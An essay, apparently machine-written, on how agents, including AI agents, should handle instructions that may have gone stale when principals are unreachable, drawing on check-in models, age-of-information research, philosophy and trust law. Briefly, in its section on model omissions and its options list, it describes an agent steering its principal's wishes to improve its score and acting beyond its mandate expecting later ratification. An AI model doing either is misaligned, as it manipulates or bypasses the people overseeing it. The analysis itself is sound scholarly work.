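# Acting on instructions from principals who may change before they can be reached

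## What makes an instruction out of date

An instruction is stale when the person who gave it would no longer give it, but whoever is carrying it out has not been told. The problem arises wherever someone works for a long time on another's behalf and the two cannot talk often. Ambassadors faced it when letters went by ship, trustees face it when they manage property under terms written decades ago, and AI systems now face it when they work for hours or days after a single request. In each case, the one doing the work suspects that the instruction no longer fits, cannot get an answer in time, and must decide without one whether to act or wait.

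In law and economics, the principal is the person or group for whom someone else acts, and the agent is the human or AI system that acts for them. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American statement of the law, under which the agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". Economists have long worried about agents whose goals differ from their principals', and about agents who know more than their principals do. But even a perfectly loyal agent can end up following an outdated instruction, because the principal may change after giving it. The agent may also know more about the job while knowing less than the principal about what the principal wants.

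The mandate is the task and the authority the principal has given for it, including the limits on that authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for managing the permissions of AI agents, lists such limits. Authority may hold only under a stated condition, until a certain date, or if several principals approve, and the agent may or may not be free to pass it on. Expiry is different from staleness. When an expiry date passes, the authority ends by its own terms, so nobody has to guess what the principal now thinks.

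Lag is the time a message takes to travel one way between principal and agent. A question and its answer therefore take two lags, and the answer is one lag old when it arrives. A check-in is an exchange in which the agent reports and the principal can confirm or change the mandate. Looking at a progress display is not a check-in. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design for agents whose users pay attention only occasionally, separates the two by letting users inspect a task without issuing a new instruction. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people delegate long tasks, found that people want check-ins at milestones or when the agent hits an ambiguity, but do not want the burden of constant management.

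Drift, finally, is change in the principal's circumstances or aims since the last message the agent received. AI researchers often use the word differently. In the taxonomy of failures in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), "goal drift" means that an agent's own decisions wander away from its objective. The principal's circumstances or aims can drift while the agent does exactly what the principal asked. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that authority can become inappropriate without any change to the agent. Changes to the agent can also put its authority in doubt. Long-lived AI agents pick up new skills and tools after someone has authorized them, and *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines when a grant of authority survives such changes. With a stale instruction, the doubt is instead about whether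 the principal still wants what they asked for.

### Slow messages and fast agents

A principal can change before an agent reaches them for two reasons. Messages may be slow, as they were for an envoy overseas and still are for a spacecraft far from Earth. Or messages may be fast, but the agent works so much faster that their speed hardly helps. An AI agent working overnight could send its user a message that arrives in under a second, but the user is asleep, and by morning the agent may have done what would have taken a person a week.

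The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw these as versions of one problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off but didn't know it was time to do so, which means a good off switch is not enough without timely information. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because no signals come back about the position of the limbs.

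Some AI agents now work for long stretches without human input. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 the median work step of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, still lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent had grown since October from under 25 minutes to over 45. Two months later, Fortune (2026) described a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs machine-learning experiments by itself. Karpathy expected the big laboratories to do the same with swarms of agents, while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges". In a later protein-design project, Anthropic gave its models one long prompt and left them to work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, one mode gave them up to 12,500 hours of processor time over a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 high-end chips running continuously.

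Some agents now have no natural end point. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes systems that sleep most of the time, wake when a timer goes off or an event arrives, work for a while, save what happened, and sleep again. The event need not be a message from the user, so an agent may apply an instruction from March to something that happened in June without hearing from anyone in between. Its stored notes carry the old instruction forward each time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists stale memory among the ways agents diverge from the people they act for.

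The harm from an out-of-date instruction depends on how likely the instruction is to have gone out of date and how much the agent does under it before finding out. Over a single night, the user probably changes very little, but the agent may do a great deal of work based on one instruction that the user would have amended in the morning. When messages travel by slow mail, the agent takes few steps, but circumstances at home have months to change.

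### Diesel for the clinics

Suppose a charity that equips rural clinics tells an AI agent to buy diesel generators for them over the next 90 days, within a fixed budget. The agent runs on a machine at a regional depot and deals with suppliers over the local network, but it can rarely exchange messages with the charity because the link to head office works only occasionally. The instruction was sensible when the charity sent it.

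Suppose that fuel prices double. The charity still wants reliable power at a cost the clinics can bear, but the facts have changed, and the agent can see this for itself, probably sooner than head office can. The agent has to interpret the instruction by asking what the charity wanted the generators for and whether buying them still serves that purpose. A careful principal can settle some of this in advance. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents that use software tools, gives the example of a user who tells the agent to confirm a purchase if the price has gone up. Such a clause brings the price change within the mandate, provided that somebody is there to confirm. The law of agency also requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would wish to have, as Kolt notes. The clinic agent can easily send that message, but it may not get a reply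 before the supplier's offer lapses.

Fuel prices might instead stay the same while the charity's board comes to prefer solar power. The agent would see nothing different at the depot and could only guess at the change from old minutes or public statements. It is unclear whether the board's change of mind binds an agent that has not heard of it. One view is that an instruction stands until the principal withdraws it, since otherwise neither the agent nor the suppliers could rely on it. Another is that the agent works for the charity and so should act on its current preference for solar panels.

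Changed facts and changed aims are harder to separate than the example suggests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences that shift because people learn something from changes of value. When people have only learned something, an assistant can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. When their values have changed, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so this aim doesn't tell the assistant which to follow. The board's switch to solar could be either kind of change. The board may have read a report that panels had become cheap. The old board would also have switched on reading that report, so the change is one of facts, though the agent cannot see them from outside head office. Or the board may have come to care about emissions. In that case, no report about prices would have moved the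 old board, and an agent that reasons from the old board's values will never arrive at solar.

Suppose instead that prices and policy stay the same but a new director takes over. The principal is the charity, which still exists, so the mandate may be intact. But even if the new director wants all the generators, the agent needs to know who may now speak for the charity. Its approval rules and contact details may be tied to the director who left, and the next message confirming an order could come from someone with no authority to send it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a related failure, in which an agent carried an engineer's place in an approval process into later decisions. As a result, someone who was no longer making the decision counted toward a rule requiring a second person's consent. The taxonomy classes this as overextension of delegated authority, which accounts for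 44 of its 695 cases. If the charity had merged with another or dissolved, the principal itself would have changed or ceased to exist, and the agent would have to ask whether it still had a principal.

### Instructions that are wrong for other reasons

A stale instruction had nothing wrong with it when it was given, but many instructions are faulty from the start. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults in users' requests to AI agents into unclear goals, false premises, missing or muddled details, and ambiguous wording, all of which are present when the user sends the request. For example, "Buy generators for the northern clinics" is ambiguous if the charity runs two groups of clinics in the north. It rests on a false premise if the charity believes the clinics have no mains power when the grid company connected them last year.

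A rough test is to imagine asking the charity whether it endorses the instruction, once on the day it was sent and once now, each time giving it the correct facts at that time.

- If the charity would have said yes then and would say no now, the instruction is stale.
- If it would have said no even then, the instruction was a mistake from the start.
- If the answer depends on which reading one puts to it, the instruction is ambiguous.
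- If it would say yes both times, and the agent merely thinks diesel a poor choice, then the agent dislikes the instruction and nothing more.

The agent cannot actually run this test. It has to supply the charity's answers itself, and an agent that favors solar will find it easy to imagine that the board now favors it too.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) offers a more exact way to write staleness down. It treats a task as a set of goals, G₀, and a change of mind as an edit that adds a goal, deletes one, or replaces one with another. The edits produce the current set, G\*. For the clinics, G₀ might be {diesel generators, within budget, within 90 days}, and the board's decision replaces the first item:

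G\* = (G₀ \ {diesel generators}) ∪ {solar panels}

The agent still holds G₀. An item is stale if it is in G₀ but no longer in G\*. Here, one of the three items is stale, while the budget and the deadline are unchanged. An added goal instead leaves the old instruction correct but incomplete.

An instruction can also be both stale and ambiguous. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier tests in which a user's aims change and found that in all of them the agent was told about the change outright. Real users may report only part of it, which leaves the agent's understanding "silently stale". If the charity's link came up for a minute and the agent received only "rethinking the diesel, more soon", it would know that something had changed but not what to buy. The simulated users in Zhang and colleagues' own test answer questions until their patience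 runs out, whereas the clinic agent mostly has nobody to ask.

### Five things the agent can do

An agent that suspects its instruction is stale, and cannot find out in time, has five broad options.

1. Carry on. It buys the diesel generators that the charity asked for.
2. Adapt. It changes the plan to fit the predicted will, meaning its own estimate of what the principal would instruct now. That might mean fewer generators, or solar panels. In the boldest form it acts on an expected command, one that it believes the principal will give later but has not given. If it steps outside the mandate, it is counting on ratification, the principal's approval after the fact.
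3. Pause. It signs nothing new and enters a safe state, in which it does little, keeps itself and its options intact, and waits for contact.
4. Treat the authority as ended. It stops buying altogether, accounts for the unspent money, and starts again only on a new instruction.
5. Refer the matter to a stand-in. It turns to someone whom the charity has named for the purpose or, failing that, someone with a good claim to speak for it.

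Agents can combine these options. The clinic agent might buy generators for the clinics in most urgent need and pause on the rest. *Calm Agent* similarly would have a task hold a question that can wait until the user returns. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists similar options: act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. It adds that the agent must allow for slow replies and for actions already underway. At the depot, asking takes little effort, but the answer may come too late to use, and a pause on day 40 does not call back a shipment that left on day 35.

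The choice depends partly on what silence means. *Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that a delegation is valid only while it rests on continuing authorization that the user can revoke. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* likewise asks whether the person can still authorize, redirect or revoke when the agent acts, and calls this "a governance variable, not an edge case". A charity that is out of reach has not revoked anything, but it has not been able to. Carrying on and treating the authority as ended each assume an answer to whether the charity's authorization is still "continuing".

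People in other fields have faced parts of this problem for much longer or under harsher conditions, but the fields differ in which side changes. For a deep-space probe, it is mostly the agent's surroundings that change, so experience with probes helps a lot with cases like doubled fuel prices and rather little with cases like a board that comes to prefer solar. An envoy with slow mail has to consider changes both at the court abroad and in the government at home. A trustee may see the beneficiaries' lives and the property's value change completely, but the person who created an irrevocable trust can no longer redirect it, so the trustee has no later instruction from that person to wait for. With corrigible AI, meaning AI disposed to let its principal correct, redirect or shut it down and to help with this, changes on the principal's side matter most, and the correction may arrive after the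 AI has acted.

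## How instructions age, and how often to check in

How long an agent can rely on an old instruction depends on how its principal tends to change. The charity's board might switch from diesel to solar in a single vote. Its wishes might also shift a little every week, or change sharply during a crisis and then return to what they were. A small model of each pattern gives a rough idea of how fast an instruction goes out of date and how often checking in is worthwhile. The figures for the charity are illustrative.

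### Sudden changes

Suppose the charity is as likely to drop its instruction on one day as on any other, however long the instruction has stood. If λ is the average number of such changes per day, the chance that an instruction of age t still holds is

exp(−λt)

With λ = 0.01, or one change every 100 days on average, the instruction has a 90% chance of holding after about ten days and a 41% chance after 90, when the generator job ends. Age counts from the day the charity sent the message, so an instruction that spent 20 days in transit has an 82% chance of holding when it arrives. Instructions with several parts age faster. If the choice of diesel, the budget and the deadline each change independently at this rate, the chance that all three survive ten days is 74%.

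In *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information*, Ferguson and Kleinrock (2023) apply the same formula to a server's copy of a file that someone may have edited elsewhere. They conclude that it is best to keep using the old information until the value it yields per day falls to the average daily value since the last update, with the update's cost subtracted before averaging. Waiting raises that average up to this point and lowers it afterwards.

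For the clinics, suppose a day's work is worth one unit under a valid instruction and nothing under a stale one, and each check-in subtracts one unit. The best interval between check-ins is then about 15 days. With a 20-day lag, it rises to between 16 and 17 days, because an answer that may be stale on arrival is worth less. If a check-in subtracted more than 100 units, the agent should never make one, since a fresh instruction yields only 100 units on average before the charity drops it.

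Ferguson and Kleinrock point out that nobody needs to know the ageing formula in advance to apply their rule. A factory owner can decide when to retool by watching output fall. The clinic agent can't do this, because a generator the charity no longer wants looks the same from the depot as one it still wants.

### Gradual drift

Wishes can also change gradually. Suppose the charity wants each clinic to be able to store a certain number of weeks of fuel, and that number changes at random every day, as likely up as down, with variance σ² per day. After t days, the expected squared gap between what the charity last asked for and what it now wants is σ²t. With σ² = 0.02, the typical gap reaches one week of fuel after 50 days.

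Let the squared gap be the loss for each day, so that a gap twice as wide does four times the harm. Each check-in costs c, messages arrive every T days, and the lag is d days. A message is d days old when it arrives and d + T days old when the next one replaces it, so its average age in use is d + T/2. The average daily loss is therefore

c/T + σ²(d + T/2)

Longer intervals save on check-ins but let the gap grow. The sum is smallest when

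T = √(2c/σ²)

With c = 1, the best interval is ten days. Ferguson and Kleinrock derive the same square root for information that loses value at a steady rate.

| Days between check-ins | Cost of check-ins per day | Loss per day, no lag | Loss per day, 20-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 0.825 |

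The lag adds σ²d, here 0.4 a day, whatever the interval, so it does not appear in the formula for the best interval. Even if messages were free and the charity wrote every hour, the agent would still be working from wishes that were 20 days old. To do better, the agent needs either a shorter lag or some knowledge of how the wishes will change.

With a 20-day lag, a question and its answer take 40 days, so an agent that wants an answer every ten days must have four questions in progress at once. Ferguson and Kleinrock likewise find that it can be best to send a request before the previous answer has arrived. They also consider users with an intermittent connection, like the depot's. The more often the link fails, and the longer it stays down, the sooner such a user should ask for an update while the link is up. The clinic agent should therefore use a working link to check in even if its last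 instruction is fairly recent.

The same formula applies to faster agents. Suppose another agent does a hundred times as much work per day under the same instruction, so that the same gap does a hundred times as much damage. Its best interval shrinks by a factor of √100, from ten days to one. It should check in ten times as often as the slow agent, but it will still do ten times as much work between check-ins.

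### Drift back to a usual position

Some wishes change for a while and then return to normal. Suppose the charity normally wants two weeks of fuel at each clinic, but a blockade has frightened it into asking for six. An agent that knows the charity can expect the figure to come down again.

Ornee and Sun (2019), in *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues*, analyze a standard model of this kind of movement, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a quantity wanders at random while something pulls it back towards a usual value μ. If the quantity was x when last observed, the best estimate t days later is

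x·exp(−θt) + μ(1 − exp(−θt))

where θ is the strength of the pull. With θ = 0.02 a day, the agent's estimate of what the charity wants slides from six weeks of fuel to four after 35 days, and to about 2.7 after 90. An agent still working to six weeks on day 90 would have an expected squared error of about 11.6, against 0.5 for one that had let its estimate slide.

The pull also limits how uncertain the agent can become. The expected squared error of the sliding estimate never exceeds σ²/2θ, which is 0.5 here. Under purely random drift, it would reach 1.8 by day 90 and keep growing. In systems where deviations amplify themselves, it grows exponentially, as Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020) note in *Age of Information*, a survey of research on stale data.

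When a principal's wishes drift unpredictably, the last instruction is still the best estimate of what they want, though a less certain one. An agent that knows only that the charity's wishes change unpredictably has a reason to get in touch, but no better figure than six weeks. Predictable drift changes the best estimate itself. If the agent knows that the charity's wishes return to two weeks, following the last instruction exactly means aiming at something the charity probably no longer wants. Whether the agent has the authority to act on its own estimate instead is a separate question.

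The sliding estimate is only as accurate as the agent's knowledge of the usual position and the strength of the pull toward it. Ornee and Sun assume that both ends of the channel know these. The clinic agent would have to work them out from a few past instructions.

### Who can see a change coming

If the charity's wishes were going to change in a predictable direction, one might expect them to have changed already. There is a good argument for this when the change comes from learning something. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995) defends the reflection principle in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*. In its sharpest form, the principle holds that a person's probability for a claim, given that their later probability for it will be x, should be x now. It follows that their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted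 by how likely they think each one is.

His example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. and revises the forecast overnight. If the forecaster's manual guarantees that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data come in, the evening forecast is too high and the forecaster should lower it at once.

The same reasoning applies to the charity. Suppose the board sees a 30% chance that solar will be cheaper than diesel within a year, and expects a report on this next month. It can expect the report to be equally likely to raise that figure to 50% or lower it to 10%, since these average 30%. It can't coherently expect the report to raise the figure on balance, because it would then have reason to raise it today. Similarly, if the board sets its fuel reserve at its best estimate of how long deliveries might stop, it may know that the estimate will change but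 not whether it will go up or down on average, which is the unpredictable drift in the ten-day model.

An order to buy diesel is a choice, though, and a choice can be easier to foresee than the belief behind it. Suppose the board buys diesel as long as it thinks diesel is more likely than not to be cheaper, and it currently puts the chance at 55%. A coming report has an 80% chance of lowering this to 45% and a 20% chance of raising it to 95%. The average is still 55%, so the board's beliefs are consistent, yet it will probably reverse its instruction next month. It might still send the order today if it could cancel cheaply.

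Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects cases in which following the principle would be foolish. Someone who knows they are about to take a drug that will convince them they can fly should not believe it beforehand. Someone eating spaghetti, who knows they will have forgotten the meal in a year, should not doubt what is on the plate. Briggs concludes that the principle applies exactly only to people who are certain they will update rationally on true evidence, and roughly to those who are nearly certain. Van Fraassen's own reply to such cases is that someone who foresees a lapse should either resolve to prevent it or decline to count the result as their own opinion. Organizations have such lapses too. The staff who remember why the charity chose diesel may leave, and a persuasive salesman may be due to visit.

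An onlooker may still be able to foresee the change. The principle relates a person's beliefs to their own later beliefs, and an agent may have evidence that its principal lacks. If the clinic agent learns that fuel ships are stuck at the port, it can predict that the board will want larger tanks once the news reaches head office. It can also predict a change if it has watched the board overreact to every previous shortage. But if the agent has only the evidence that the board has, and no reason to think the board has misread it, the agent can't predict any better than the board which way the board's beliefs will move.

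The argument doesn't cover changes of aim. Van Fraassen describes a boy, Pierino, who values one block as much as three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. A trader could buy three marbles from him now for one block and sell them back next year for nine, leaving him with eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen suspects that something is wrong with Pierino's outlook, though he no longer thinks that arguments from such losing trades are a good foundation. The trades show that people can lose out when their values change, even if they foresee the change, but not that Pierino is wrong about marbles today, because he isn't ignoring any evidence about what they are worth.

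The charity's outgoing board could be in the same position. It may know that the members elected to replace it care more about emissions and will choose solar, and still rationally want diesel. An agent that has read the election results can also foresee the change. So an agent has the best chance of predicting its principal's next instruction when it has seen news that the principal hasn't, or when the principal's aims are about to change for reasons other than new information. In the election case, the agent's forecast may be excellent, but the instruction it predicts will reflect what different people want.

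### Who should start the message

Communications engineers have studied a problem similar to checking in for more than a decade. The "age of information" is the time since the source generated the newest message that the receiver has. It drops to the message's travel time on each delivery, then grows as time passes until the next one. In 2012, Kaul, Yates and Gruteser analyzed how often a source should send updates through a queue. According to the survey by Yates and colleagues, the work grew out of simulations of cars that broadcast safety messages to one another. When a source sends as fast as possible, updates pile up in the queue and are old by the time they get through, so sending fewer can leave the receiver better informed. Requests to a busy principal pile up in the same way, so an agent that asks for instructions every hour may get answers to questions it asked a week ago.

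Age is a crude measure because some facts stay accurate longer than others. *Sampling for Data Freshness Optimization* (2018) contrasts a car's position, which can be useless for steering after half a second, with its engine temperature, which remains good enough for minutes. The clinics' locations will likewise stay accurate longer than the supplier's quoted price, so it makes little sense to reconfirm both on the same schedule.

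Sending a message when something has changed is better still. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, studied an observer who reports a randomly drifting quantity to a distant estimator over a channel with random delays. They proved that the observer should wait until the previous report has arrived and then send a new one as soon as the quantity has moved a set distance from the last reported value. When reports are rare or delays short, this cuts the average squared error to a third of what the best timetable achieves with the same number of reports.

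In the fuel example with no lag, the charity would do best to write whenever its preferred reserve had moved about four days' worth of fuel from the figure in its last message. It would write every 17 days on average instead of every ten, and the total daily loss would fall from 0.2 to about 0.12. The loss from lag would not change, because the average delay appears in full in Sun and colleagues' formulas for both policies. A 20-day lag would still add 0.4 to the charity's daily loss.

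This improvement depends on whether the sender can see the deviation. The charity can see how far its wishes have moved from its last instruction, while the agent knows only what the instruction was and how old it is. Check-ins that the agent starts therefore have to follow a timetable, which the agent can at best adjust for what it observes locally.

*Push- and Pull-based Effective Communication in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Talli, Mason and colleagues, 2024) compares the two arrangements directly. In its simulations, a base station observed the state of a system, and a separate device had to act on the system without observing it. Either the base station decided when to send updates ("push"), or the device requested them ("pull"). Across randomly generated systems with 30 states, push always earned a higher reward. When the system was hard to predict, the device in the pull arrangement requested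 an update at every step if the penalty for requesting was low, and never requested one if the penalty was high. In the push arrangement, the base station could send updates only when something unexpected happened.

Talli and colleagues warn that push can do worse in practice, because the two sides have to coordinate. What the device should do depends on when the base station will report, and vice versa, and finding the best pair of policies is computationally hard in general. The charity also has difficulties that a base station doesn't, because its people have to remember that the agent is still running, recall what they last asked for, and notice that their own wishes have changed. A board that has moved on to solar may forget that someone at a depot is still buying diesel.

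Each side should start messages about the changes it can see. The agent should report the doubled fuel price, and the charity should report the board's vote. *Integrated Push-and-Pull Update Model for Goal-Oriented Effective Communication* (2024) describes a formal version in which either side may start an exchange. Scheduled check-ins are still useful to catch changes the charity forgets to mention.

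If the charity has promised to write after any large change, the agent can also learn from its silence. Engineers call this "negative information", and *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) makes perfect communication a condition. *Foundations of Value of Information* (2024) makes the related point that a sender's rule for when to transmit affects how the receiver should estimate the state. With a 20-day lag, silence is at best evidence that there had been no large change as of 20 days ago. If the link may be down, or the charity never made the promise, this evidence is much weaker.

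### What the model leaves out

The agent will rarely know λ or σ². This uncertainty does limited harm when the agent chooses an interval. With no lag, an agent that overestimates σ² fourfold will check in every five days instead of ten, and its daily loss will rise only from 0.2 to 0.25. The uncertainty matters more when the agent judges whether an old instruction still holds. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018, which still averages 0.01. The chance that the instruction survives 90 days is then 52%, not 41%, because the charity may be one that seldom changes its mind. The agent also learns about these rates slowly, since it sees its principal's changes only when a message arrives.

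Many aims are not numbers. There is no obvious distance between diesel and solar, or between one director's priorities and the next one's, so the squared gap cannot be calculated. The sudden-change model handles such cases only by treating every change as total, even though the board's switch to solar would leave the budget and the deadline as they were. Harm is also not always spread evenly over days. If a single signature on day 40 commits the whole budget, the useful time to check in is day 39, or well before that if there is a lag, whatever the formula gives.

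The most serious omission is the agent's own influence on its principal. Sun and colleagues assume that the quantity drifts in the same way however often anyone samples it, but a principal's wishes can change in response to what the agent says and does. If the agent asks "Do you still want diesel?", the board may start thinking about solar, and if it dwells on the solar supplier's delays in a report, the board may stop. Once 30 generators have arrived, the charity may come to prefer diesel because it now has mechanics who know the machines. An agent judged on how closely its work matches its principal's current wishes could improve its score by steering those wishes, and check-ins would give it a convenient way to do so.

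## When authority bends or ends: trustees and agents in law

An agent may estimate a 60% chance that an instruction is out of date and still not know whether departing from it is allowed. Courts have ruled on similar questions for centuries. They apply trust law when someone manages property under terms another person wrote, and agency law when someone acts for a principal who can still give orders. Most of the rules relevant here are American, but the leading cases on agents who could not reach their principals are English.

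### Who can still redirect a trust

In a trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries. Suppose a donor gives a trustee $2 million, and the written terms require the trustee to spend it on diesel generators for rural clinics. The donor is the settlor and the clinics are, in effect, the beneficiaries.

If a trust is revocable, the donor, called the settlor, can rewrite the terms or take the money back, so the trustee is in much the same position as an agent. CALI's *Modification and Termination of Trusts*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, gives the traditional rule that settlors can revoke only if they reserved the right in the trust document. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, reverses this rule and makes a trust revocable unless the document makes it irrevocable. Under the Code, a trustee who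 does not know that the settlor has revoked the trust is not liable for continuing to follow its terms.

If the trust is irrevocable, a donor who comes to prefer solar cannot impose that preference on the trustee. The donor needs the consent of every beneficiary to change the terms, as CALI explains. The beneficiaries also have limited power to act alone. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts court refused to give a 21-year-old the money a parent had left in trust for him until he turned 30, although he was the only beneficiary. Courts still follow the rule that beneficiaries cannot end a trust early while one of its material purposes remains. In a New Jersey case that CALI reprints, two daughters aged 20 and 18 tried to give up their share of their late father's trust so that their mother could have the money at once. The appeal court refused because the father had wanted to keep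 the capital for the daughters and had expected his widow to largely support herself.

The trustee of an irrevocable trust serves the purposes that the settlor fixed at signing. A later change in the settlor's aims does not affect the trustee's duties, but a change in circumstances may.

### Deviation and cy-près

The doctrine of deviation lets a court change a trust's terms to deal with circumstances the settlor did not anticipate. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances* enacts the main version, § 412 of the Uniform Trust Code. In such circumstances, a court may change the terms or end the trust if doing so "will further the purposes of the trust". As far as practicable, the change must follow "the settlor's probable intention". A court may also change administrative terms, such as rules about investments, if keeping them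 would be impracticable or wasteful.

In effect, the judge predicts what the settlor would want if they knew the current facts but kept their original aims. The judge could move the donor's trust from diesel to solar because the clinics can no longer afford fuel, but not because the donor has since come to care about emissions.

Courts could once depart from a trust's terms only if obeying them would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes, a test Edmonds quoted when dissenting in *In re the Testamentary Trust Under the Will of Stuchell*. Under § 66 of the newer *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, as under the Code, a court may change the terms if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, the change would further those purposes. Those circumstances may have existed when the settlor signed, so courts can also correct some instructions that were mistaken from the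 start.

A Washington case that CALI reprints shows how hard the prediction can be. A couple, both dead by the time of the case, had left money in trusts that would eventually pay out to their grandchildren, provided they had reached 35. One granddaughter, Nancy, developed a severe mental illness and moved to a state hospital. She stood to receive about half of $1.3 million, and the state would probably take her share to cover her treatment. Her father, the trustee, asked the court to put it into a special-needs trust instead. The trial judge refused, reasoning that the grandparents had wanted the money to pay for medical care. The appeal court told the judge to reconsider, finding it clear that the grandparents "would have wanted a different result". Both courts accepted that circumstances had changed in a way the grandparents had not foreseen, but they disagreed about what the grandparents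 would have wanted.

Section 66 also requires a trustee to ask a court to change an administrative term if the trustee knows, or should know, that circumstances justify the change and that leaving the term alone could cause substantial harm. The Uniform Trust Code leaves this duty out, so in many states the trustee may go to court under § 412, but that section does not require it.

Charitable gifts are also subject to a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". If the charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, § 413 of the Code lets a court redirect the money to a similar purpose. Traditionally, the court first had to find that the donor had a general wish to do good beyond the particular project, and otherwise the gift failed. The Code presumes such a wish.

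### A failing newspaper and a rich county

Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911, leaving his newspaper shares in trust. His will barred the trustees from selling stock in the company that published the New York *World* "under any circumstances whatever". According to Foley, in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1931), the company's newspapers lost nearly $2 million in 1930 despite savings of $1.25 million, and the reserves would last no more than three months. The trustees, Pulitzer's three sons, wanted the company to sell the papers. The Fort Worth Press (1931) reported a plan to combine them with the New York *Telegram*.

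Foley, the judge in charge of the estate, ruled that the trustees could take part in the sale. Their lawyers had argued that Pulitzer banned the sale of shares but not of the company's assets. Foley saw some merit in this but preferred the broader ground that, in an emergency, a court could read a power of sale into a will even if the will prohibited one. He thought that Pulitzer's main purpose must have been to give his children an income and pass the capital on to his grandchildren, and that a man of his business ability could not have meant the papers to continue "from mere vanity" until nothing was left.

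But Pulitzer's own words suggest that he may have cared more about the paper than about the money. He wrote that he had sacrificed his health and strength to the *World*, and that he had run it "from motives higher than mere gain". The Pulitzer Foley described is closer to a typical sensible businessman than to the man who wrote the will. Any agent that predicts what its principal would want can likewise substitute a typical person for the principal, especially if it knows a lot about people in general and little about the principal. The ruling is easier to defend on the facts, since refusing permission would probably have lost the trust's money without saving the *World*.

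In the Buck Trust case, the trustee could still follow the donor's instructions. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil stock to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. The stock was worth roughly $10 million at first, but after Shell bought the oil company in 1979, the fund held more than $250 million. The trustee, the San Francisco Foundation, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The judge refused in 1986, reasoning that Marin still had charitable needs, so Buck's purpose was neither impossible nor impracticable, and that the prospect of doing more good elsewhere was not a sufficient reason to change it. The foundation gave up the trusteeship.

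Buck might well have chosen differently if she had known how large the fund would become. But a trustee who can always find a better use for the money could use that argument to rewrite almost any gift. The ruling protects donors from trustees who merely disagree with them. In 2000, the Uniform Trust Code added "wasteful" to the grounds for cy-près, which might give a trustee in the foundation's position a somewhat better case today.

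### Why trustees ask first

Trustees sometimes act first and defend themselves later. Foley relied on a nineteenth-century case in which a will allowed the trustee to sell certain shares only after the testator's widow died. The shares were highly speculative, so the trustee sold them while she was alive, and New York's highest court upheld the sale. The judges feared that under a stricter rule a trustee would have to "stand idly by until the trust fund has entirely disappeared".

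That trustee took a considerable risk, because trustees who break the terms of a trust may have to cover the loss themselves. Asking a court first is safer and fairly easy. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee may seek a ruling even when there is no dispute, as LawNews.tv notes in *Can Courts Bless a Trustees Decision*. Foley thought that Pulitzer's sons had no choice but to ask, since their father's will appeared to prohibit what they wanted and there was "no self-help available to them".

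A hearing also protects people who cannot speak for themselves. Fifteen of Pulitzer's descendants stood to receive the capital eventually. Fourteen of them were children, and the court heard from special guardians on their behalf. The sons were in an awkward position because they held shares in the company personally as well as in trust. A judge with nothing to gain from the sale was better placed to decide whether the will allowed it.

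Under the *Oregon Revised Statutes* (2015), § 130.205, a trustee can end a trust in unanticipated circumstances without going to court, but only if this is consistent with the trust's material purposes and all the qualified beneficiaries consent. The trustee must not be a beneficiary or have a duty to support one. For a charitable trust, the state's Attorney General must also agree. Settlors can also prepare for surprises by giving an independent third party the power to change or end the trust, as CALI describes.

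### What an agent may assume

Agents differ from trustees because their principals remain in charge. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries act as substitutes who decide what is best for the people they serve. DeMott, a law professor and Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, concludes that an agent must read instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. A change in the principal's aims therefore matters to an agent in a way it does not to the trustee of an irrevocable trust.

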